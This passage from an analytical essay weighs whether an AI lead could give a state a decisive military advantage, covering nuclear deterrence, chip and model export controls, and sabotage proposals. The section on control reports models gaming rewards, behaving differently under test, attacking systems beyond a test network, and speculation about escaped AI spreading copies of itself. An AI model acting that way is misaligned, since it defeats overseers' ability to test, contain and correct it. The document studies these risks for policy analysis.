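People who expect rapid adoption reply that superintelligence, unlike earlier inventions, could help with its own adoption by studying an organisation, adapting to it and learning on the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes their point that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That example is weak evidence of how quickly armies would adopt AI, because signing up for a chatbot takes a few minutes and does not involve replacing a fleet. The idea that AI could solve its own adoption problems is more plausible, at least for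 planning and paperwork.

Aschenbrenner expects robots to end the shortage of labour as well. Robot factories would build more robots, and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent a year, it would become almost 14 times as large in a decade and would support a much larger army. But if a rival started growing at the same rate a year later, the head start would leave the leader's economy only 30 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth at this rate would be decisive only if the rival failed to copy it for many years.

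### What a twelve-month lead would be worth

Suppose a state is 12 months ahead in AI research and wants to build a new kind of force, such as a large fleet of underwater drones. Without AI, this would take six years. The figures in the table are invented, and in practice some of the steps would overlap.

| Step | Without AI | AI speeds up design only | Speed needed to finish in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
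| Design and software | 12 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Prototypes and tests | 18 months | 18 months | 3 months |
| Factories and supply chains | 18 months | 18 months | 3 months |
| Production | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Training and organisation | 12 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Total | 72 months | 61 months | 12 months |

If AI speeds up only the design, the leader has its fleet after 61 months. A rival that gets equally good AI a year later, and then works at the same speed, has its own fleet after 73 months. The leader therefore still has a year in which it alone has the new force. In general:

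time as sole owner = research lead + rival's building time − leader's building time

That year might be enough to win a war, but the rival has had good AI for 49 of the 61 months. It could use that time to develop and install countermeasures instead of copying the fleet. If this took 24 months, the countermeasures would be ready after 36 months, about two years before the fleet. A rival with better factories could even finish its own fleet first. If it needed 48 months to build the fleet instead of 61, it would finish after 60 months, one month ahead of the leader.

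To benefit from its lead without relying on the rival's mistakes, the leader would have to finish before the rival had comparable AI. As the last column shows, all the work after the design would have to go about five and a half times faster, taking 11 months instead of 60. Automation would have to speed up physical tests, construction, the supply of materials and the training of troops, as well as research.

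A speed-up of this size is possible. The test vehicle Aires Tide took about five months instead of two years, although it was a single unarmed vehicle. Ukraine's output of millions of FPV drones shows that a country can produce a simple weapon in huge numbers within a few years. Los Alamos, however, expects to reach its 2026 legal target for producing plutonium cores two years late. The argument therefore applies much better to simple weapons made from commercial parts than to submarines or nuclear warheads.

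The lead could also be shorter than 12 months. The British AI Security Institute estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. With a lead of five months, the 60 months of work after the design would have to shrink to four, a fifteenfold speed-up. The real gap may be longer, because the estimate covers only hacking and companies have stronger models they have not released. But even a long lead could disappear immediately if a rival stole the leading model's weights.

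Katzke and Futerman consider such theft hard to prevent. The wartime atomic project leaked important information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy. Cutting a laboratory off from the internet and watching its staff closely would help, but these measures could drive away the best researchers. Concentrating the work in one place would also make the project easier to destroy in a single attack. Aschenbrenner shares the concern about theft and thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the secrets of American laboratories.

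The first of two good replies to the example is that the leader's AI would keep improving, so the model the rival had after 12 months would be far behind the leader's newest one. The leader might then find ways around the rival's countermeasures as fast as the rival could install them. This would be an advantage in software, but it would matter less where both sides were waiting for factories to be built, because a better design does not speed up construction.

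The other reply is that some advantages hardly need factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be decisive even before they were widely used. They could shut down opposing armed forces by hacking, or direct a limited number of drones to threaten every opposing leader. Pruet and colleagues describe another possible advantage, better planning. If an attractive move leads into a trap eight steps later, a commander whose AI looks ten steps ahead will avoid it, but one whose AI looks only six steps ahead will not. A modest difference in computing power could then suddenly matter a great deal.

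These are the most plausible ways for a short lead to produce a military advantage, because they mostly use existing weapons and networks. They also have the weaknesses of those weapons. The victim can repair its computers, and a plan that works in a simulation may fail if it relies on wrong information. A state could gain a great deal this way and still be unable to defeat a nuclear-armed rival.

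### Whether new forces would overcome nuclear deterrence

A leader that did field a far better army than anyone else's could have conquered its rivals one after another in the world before 1945. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed this by turning wars between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions. Each side "bids" by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is losing.

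North Korea shows how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. It has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly better army, but it has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. An even larger American economy or a more advanced army would not obviously change this, because a country that expected to lose its independence would have little reason to hold back its missiles.

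The leader in AI would therefore have to destroy or block nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, which would be extremely difficult even with much better technology. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible, through better sensors, tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces from within, and thousands of interceptors for each missile. Fearon replies that the rival would have many options, including some that require no advanced AI. It could move missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarines cannot follow, or hide bombs in the attacker's cities in advance.

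Fearon intends his argument to cover superintelligence as well as weaker AI, and he expects both to have limits. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between attack plans, even a superintelligent AI cannot predict the choice without information about the toss.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge what superintelligence could not do. They compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is a fair warning against confident denials. But an appeal to inventions that nobody can describe is not evidence that they are possible, and one could appeal equally well to unknown defences. Fearon also points out that if an AI could do almost anything, no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

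A lead in AI could still matter in wars over interests for which neither side would risk nuclear destruction. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He expects advanced AI to favour defenders overall once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and weapons. That is only a guess, but the war in Ukraine has been consistent with it.

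### Whether the holder would control the AI

Unlike the atomic bomb, which had no goals of its own, a superintelligent AI that planned and acted for itself might pursue goals that its developers had not intended and resist their attempts to stop it. The state that built it could then lose the advantage even if all four premises were true. Some people expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the world, while others expect superintelligence to cause human extinction. Both groups expect AI to become immensely powerful. According to Amadori and colleagues, the main difference is that only the first group expects the AI's owners to remain in control.

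Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a decisive advantage also make loss of control more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's army too. A decisive lead also requires AI to improve very quickly, which would leave researchers little time to develop safeguards. Safeguards that worked on one model might fail on a much more capable successor, and competition would tempt researchers to put less effort into safety.

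Caution would use up some of the lead and make the leader less likely to field its forces in time. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that the leading country might have to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure its AI was safe. In the example above, that would cut the lead from twelve months to six. After one month of design, the leader would have five months to do the remaining 60 months of work, which would have to go 12 times faster instead of five and a half.

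Current models provide some evidence that control is a real problem. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to obtain a reward. Frontier models can also often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so good test results are less reassuring. In the British cyber tests, models attacked real systems outside the simulated network. Breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from seizing power, but these problems occurred in systems much weaker than the superintelligence this argument requires.

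Experts disagree about how likely a complete loss of control is. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review from the same year, according to which it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none. A state relying on superintelligence for its security would have to accept this uncertainty, while a state with atomic bombs could at least assume that the bombs would not move on their own.

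An AI that escaped might pass the advantage to someone else. Rendall and colleagues relay the suggestion that it could send copies of itself and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and offer to help them dominate the world. This is speculation, but it shows why sole ownership is less secure for a program than for a bomb.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour crisis exercises that RAND began running in spring 2025 to explore how the American government might react if AI escaped human control. Participants played senior officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread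 around the world and begun to take over factories.

The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict, possibly over Taiwan. If the AI was acting alone, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop it from spreading, which they could hardly do while preparing for a conflict with China. Many also thought current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted better tools for analysing AI, backup communications and a way to shut down selected machines.

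The exercises do not show how likely such an escape is, because the scenario assumed it. About 50 people took part, and roughly two-thirds were analysts rather than current or former officials. Still, the results suggest that other countries might mistake an accident for an attack by the state that built the AI, and retaliate.

Even an obedient AI might not serve the whole state. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of it would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign armies. They could use it to stage a coup, even in a country that built superintelligence to protect its democracy, and soldiers could not stop them by refusing to take part.

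A government might build superintelligence despite these risks. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. They consider the two outcomes equally bad. If they care only about national survival, they would then choose to build it. They would decide against it if they put the chance that China will build one at 5 percent, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence.

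## Deterrence and control when the weapon is software

Nuclear weapons have influenced politics mostly as a threat, often between states that could not defeat one another. If software could deter, it might influence politics in the same way without giving any state a decisive advantage. Its effect would also depend on how many states and groups had it, and code is much harder to restrict to a few owners than uranium.

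### The conditions of deterrence

A threat of retaliation works best when the opponent can see the weapon, believes its owner would use it, and expects it to work. The owner also has to be able to identify an attacker, who could otherwise hope to escape blame.

A single exploit is hard to use as a visible deterrent, because showing it invites a patch. An AI model that can find many exploits is much easier to show. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, software makers could fix the flaws it had found, but the model could still find others. A state could even demonstrate such a model on flaws that everyone had already patched, without revealing any it wanted to keep secret. Zhou's speech two months later suggests that a foreign audience took Mythos seriously, although he responded by promoting a Chinese equivalent.

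Such a demonstration would not show lasting damage to a government's own machines, which is what the government would fear most. A state could invite observers to watch a model wreck a replica of a power station, much as the United States invited observers to Bikini. But the observers might doubt that their own power stations were equally vulnerable, and they would learn which safety devices to install.

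Nuclear threats are frightening but hard to believe over small stakes, because carrying them out could be suicidal. A government could more plausibly order a cyberattack over a trade dispute, but the threat might not frighten an opponent who expects the attack to fail or engineers to restore power the same day. Nuclear weapons may also deter severe cyberattacks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

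A nuclear threat also lasts, because a rival that builds its own bombs still cannot stop incoming ones. But a rival with its own AI model can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, whereas the best downloadable models are months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A state relying on its lead in AI might have to renew its threat several times a year. The threat would last longest against old industrial equipment, which operators are slow to update.

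Retaliation also requires knowing whom to strike. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and few states have nuclear missiles, but AI agents can attack from rented servers in any country. Anthropic used account data to help identify some of those who misused its models. Nobody keeps such records when an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, so the spread of capable models could make cyberattacks harder to deter.

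| Condition | Nuclear arsenal | Secret exploit | AI that finds many exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes: a test does not reveal a defence | No: showing it invites a patch | Partly: tests show skill at hacking but not physical damage |
| Believable | Yes, if the stakes are high enough | Doubtful: the attack may fail | More than for one exploit, since the owner can try many times |
| Lasting | Decades | Until the next patch | As long as attackers stay ahead of defenders |
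| Attributable | Usually | Often doubtful | Often doubtful, especially with downloadable models |

### Whether deterrence could rest on AI

There is little support for the idea that countries will use AI to threaten the kind of punishment they now threaten with nuclear weapons, which is one possible meaning of Palantir's statement that a new era of deterrence will rest on AI. No country can credibly threaten to destroy a city within hours using any known AI system, and a threat based on hacking would need constant renewal.

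The claim makes more sense if it refers to *deterrence by denial*, convincing attackers that they will fail instead of threatening to punish them afterwards. Fast targeting and large numbers of drones could make an invasion look hopeless. Ukraine's drones have inflicted heavy losses on advancing Russian forces, which might discourage a future attacker. But states deterred one another with strong defences long before 1945, and better defences do not end the atomic age. China has roughly tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, and the United States is spending billions on new plutonium cores for warheads.

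A deterrent made of software also depends on whoever supplies it. In *The Algorithmic Deterrent*, Carneiro raises this question of sovereignty for states without "algorithmic independence". A country that buys an artillery piece can keep firing it after a quarrel with the seller, while the ammunition lasts. But if its targeting software runs on a foreign company's servers, that company or the company's government can switch the software off.

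### What inspectors could count

Controls on nuclear weapons rely on the scarcity of *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Inspectors can weigh it, and a theft leaves less in the store. Stealing a model leaves the original in place. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it would take:

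8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

That is a little over two hours. A thief who copied at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would need about nine days. Some developers also publish their weights, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they then lose control of them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

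Advanced chips are the most obvious target for control. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat them like enriched uranium, because only a few companies can make them and most of the chips end up in large data centres. Governments would license exports, track each shipment, and check that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips. Software built into each chip could report its location.

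The comparison with uranium works better for training a model than for running one. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips for months, but a few servers can run a finished copy. Chips are also general-purpose, so counting them does not reveal whether they are being used to design weapons or to answer customers' questions.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the electricity use with the work the owner had declared. But to find out what the chips were doing, they would need to see code the owner wanted to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system inspect the code on site and report only whether the owner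 was keeping to the agreement. They call this speculative, and both sides would first have to agree that nobody had tampered with the AI.

Skilled people are scarce too, but governments can hardly ration them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an American superintelligence project would have to draw a large share of its top researchers from among Chinese nationals. Excluding them would protect secrets but deprive the project of much of the talent.

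| What a government wants to control | Main scarce input | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Amount of material, enrichment plants, reactors |
| Training a frontier model | Advanced chips, large data centres, researchers | Number of chips, electricity use, possibly code |
| Running a stolen or published model | A few servers | Very little |
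| Image recognition for drones | Labelled pictures | Very little, apart from the drones |

### Weapons that need only small models

Gupta and Reddie use the term "LLM mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, set a threshold of 10^26 calculations for training a model. Suppose an image-recognition model for drones needs 100 billion calculations to learn from one picture, and trains on 100,000 pictures 100 times each:

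10^11 × 100,000 × 100 = 10^18 calculations

Based on these invented figures, the drone model is at one hundred-millionth of the threshold. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the model would still be far too small for the rule to cover. The small computers that run such models on Ukrainian drones are about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip.

Gupta and Reddie's other example is Zhousidun, a Chinese collection of labelled pictures created to train a model that recognises radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a model would need good pictures far more than it would need advanced chips.

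Chip controls also have gaps for large models. According to Gupta and Reddie, Chinese companies trained the language models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with American export rules. The rules have also been unstable. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued worldwide limits on chips and model weights, and within four months it announced it would withdraw them. That December, the Trump administration allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, terms on which a government would probably not sell enriched uranium to a rival.

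Gupta and Reddie think the rules drifted because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. They propose judging systems by what they can do and what their owners intend, with regularly updated tests of abilities relevant to weapons. This would cover small models, but a government can test only the systems it knows about, and a targeting model is easy to hide because it fits on a memory stick. Chip controls remain more useful against capabilities that need frontier models, such as the most advanced exploit writing, at least until smaller models can do the same.

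### Frontier models as strategic goods

In 2026 the United States began to control finished AI models as well as chips. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to create secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

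The order also set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials can choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It partly follows the approach Gupta and Reddie recommend, because it tests abilities instead of counting calculations, but it does so only for hacking.

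Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

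Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected that other public models could do the same and that defenders make such requests every day. The government's letter gave no details and this is only Anthropic's account of it, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the government's evidence was. But the example shows why it is hard to control models by purpose, since someone repairing software and someone attacking it may ask for the same thing.

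Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after a review of "diversion risks" (the risks of goods reaching people who should not have them), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A foreign army relying on either model would have gone without it for 19 days.

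OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), which also warned that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

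Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary framework was licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing and suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for resisting some military uses of its models. Just Security argued that compulsory approval would need a legal basis that the order does not invoke.

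OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after a competitor's product had disappeared. That timing supports these critics, but it does not prove that OpenAI would otherwise have refused. The government has also made the framework hard to assess. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that officials had finalised it in August without publishing it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that in November they declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could still share those models with other governments.

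Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but they want clear rules and a legal basis for doing so. Even a well-designed system of this kind could not recall a model that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers the company controlled.

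### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using threats to control the most dangerous projects. They argue that no great power would sit by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. Other states would sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting one. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would increase the pressure in steps:

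1. Spies find out what the project is doing, for example by breaking into researchers' phones.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly spoil the training data or make chips fail, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy data centres or power stations.
5. The state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

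The second step is easy to hide, because training often goes wrong without sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such threats already exist, since data centres are hard to defend. To keep a small attack from starting a war, they want states to build data centres far from cities, use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, and explain in advance how they would escalate. They also advise states not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

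One weak point is the assumption that outsiders can observe progress in AI and interrupt it in time. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, argues that once AI could improve itself without human help, the decisive stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that inspections would support earlier limits.

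*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the proposal also requires projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, but open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage them. A state could not easily leave a weakness that only its rivals' spies would find.

Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at fully autonomous AI research, but AI is taking over this research gradually, so there may be no single day when the line is crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can also deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but it is probably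 more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival sabotage it. If p is the chance of successful sabotage, trying is worthwhile as long as:

(1 − p) × value of success > cost of the project

If success is worth ten times the cost, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is at least 90 percent. If the rival's response would stop the project and also do harm worth 100 times its cost, a chance of about 8 percent would be enough to deter. Nuclear retaliation can therefore deter without being certain, while sabotage alone would have to be almost certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a project down. Protecting a data centre takes time and money, and a state that refused all inspections would reveal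 its intentions.

Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that racing also raises the risk of escalation, but still considers escalation a serious drawback of sabotage. It predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and methods will make powerful AI easier to build. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to last only for some years, until states can set up reliable inspections.

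Delaney put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence at about 70 percent. He gave 60 percent to China then delaying the American project by at least six months, and 60 percent to the United States backing down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely. Delaney also points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others, because it cannot compete in AI.

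### The case against the nuclear comparison

Many critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. A bomb has one main use, while the same AI model can write exploits, teach chemistry and do someone's accounts, and most of its uses are civilian. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but the level of uranium enrichment separates them fairly well from military ones. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. AI has no similar gap between helpful and dangerous levels of skill, so strict controls also affect ordinary users, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

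Ownership also differs, since a government built the first atomic bombs and decided how to use them, whereas companies build frontier models and sell access to them. Torenberg (2026), in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, imagines a private company that invents the atomic bomb in 1945 and offers it to President Truman with a device that disables it over cities. Torenberg, who works for the investment firm a16z, concludes that if AI is like the bomb, a company should not dictate how the government may use it. Critics of the comparison can argue instead that AI is unlike the bomb, because most people accept private ownership of AI but would not accept it for nuclear weapons. However, people's current view of AI does not establish how dangerous it could become.

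AI also advances gradually, whereas the atomic bomb went from theory to destroying a city with no weaker version in between. AI models improve every few months, rivals soon follow, and users discover the effects over time. Even Mythos Preview, which alarmed governments, was only months ahead of the earlier trend. A government waiting for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima might overlook harm that builds up slowly.

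*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than a sudden nuclear attack, an idea from the early Cold War. Scientists later recognised that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. On this view, AI is more likely to do harm through complicated chains of effects that nobody can predict well. This fits failures such as the CrowdStrike outage, which spread through interdependent systems, better than it fits a deliberate drone attack.

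The comparison can also lead to bad policy. Gupta and Reddie argue that rules based on computing power favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and can leave poorer countries dependent on foreign services. Those countries face more immediate dangers from imported surveillance systems, which these rules mostly don't cover.

Defenders of the comparison do not claim that AI is the same as a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology together, since all three have both peaceful and catastrophic uses. They acknowledge that AI also resembles electricity and the printing press, but think those comparisons leave out the danger to national security.

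The critics are right about AI as a whole, and their argument is a good reason not to copy nuclear policy wholesale, but it is weaker when applied to particular capabilities. A model used mostly for harmless tasks such as bookkeeping could still help someone make a deadly pathogen. Gradual progress is reassuring only if governments use the extra time, and replacing the software in power stations and other infrastructure often takes years.
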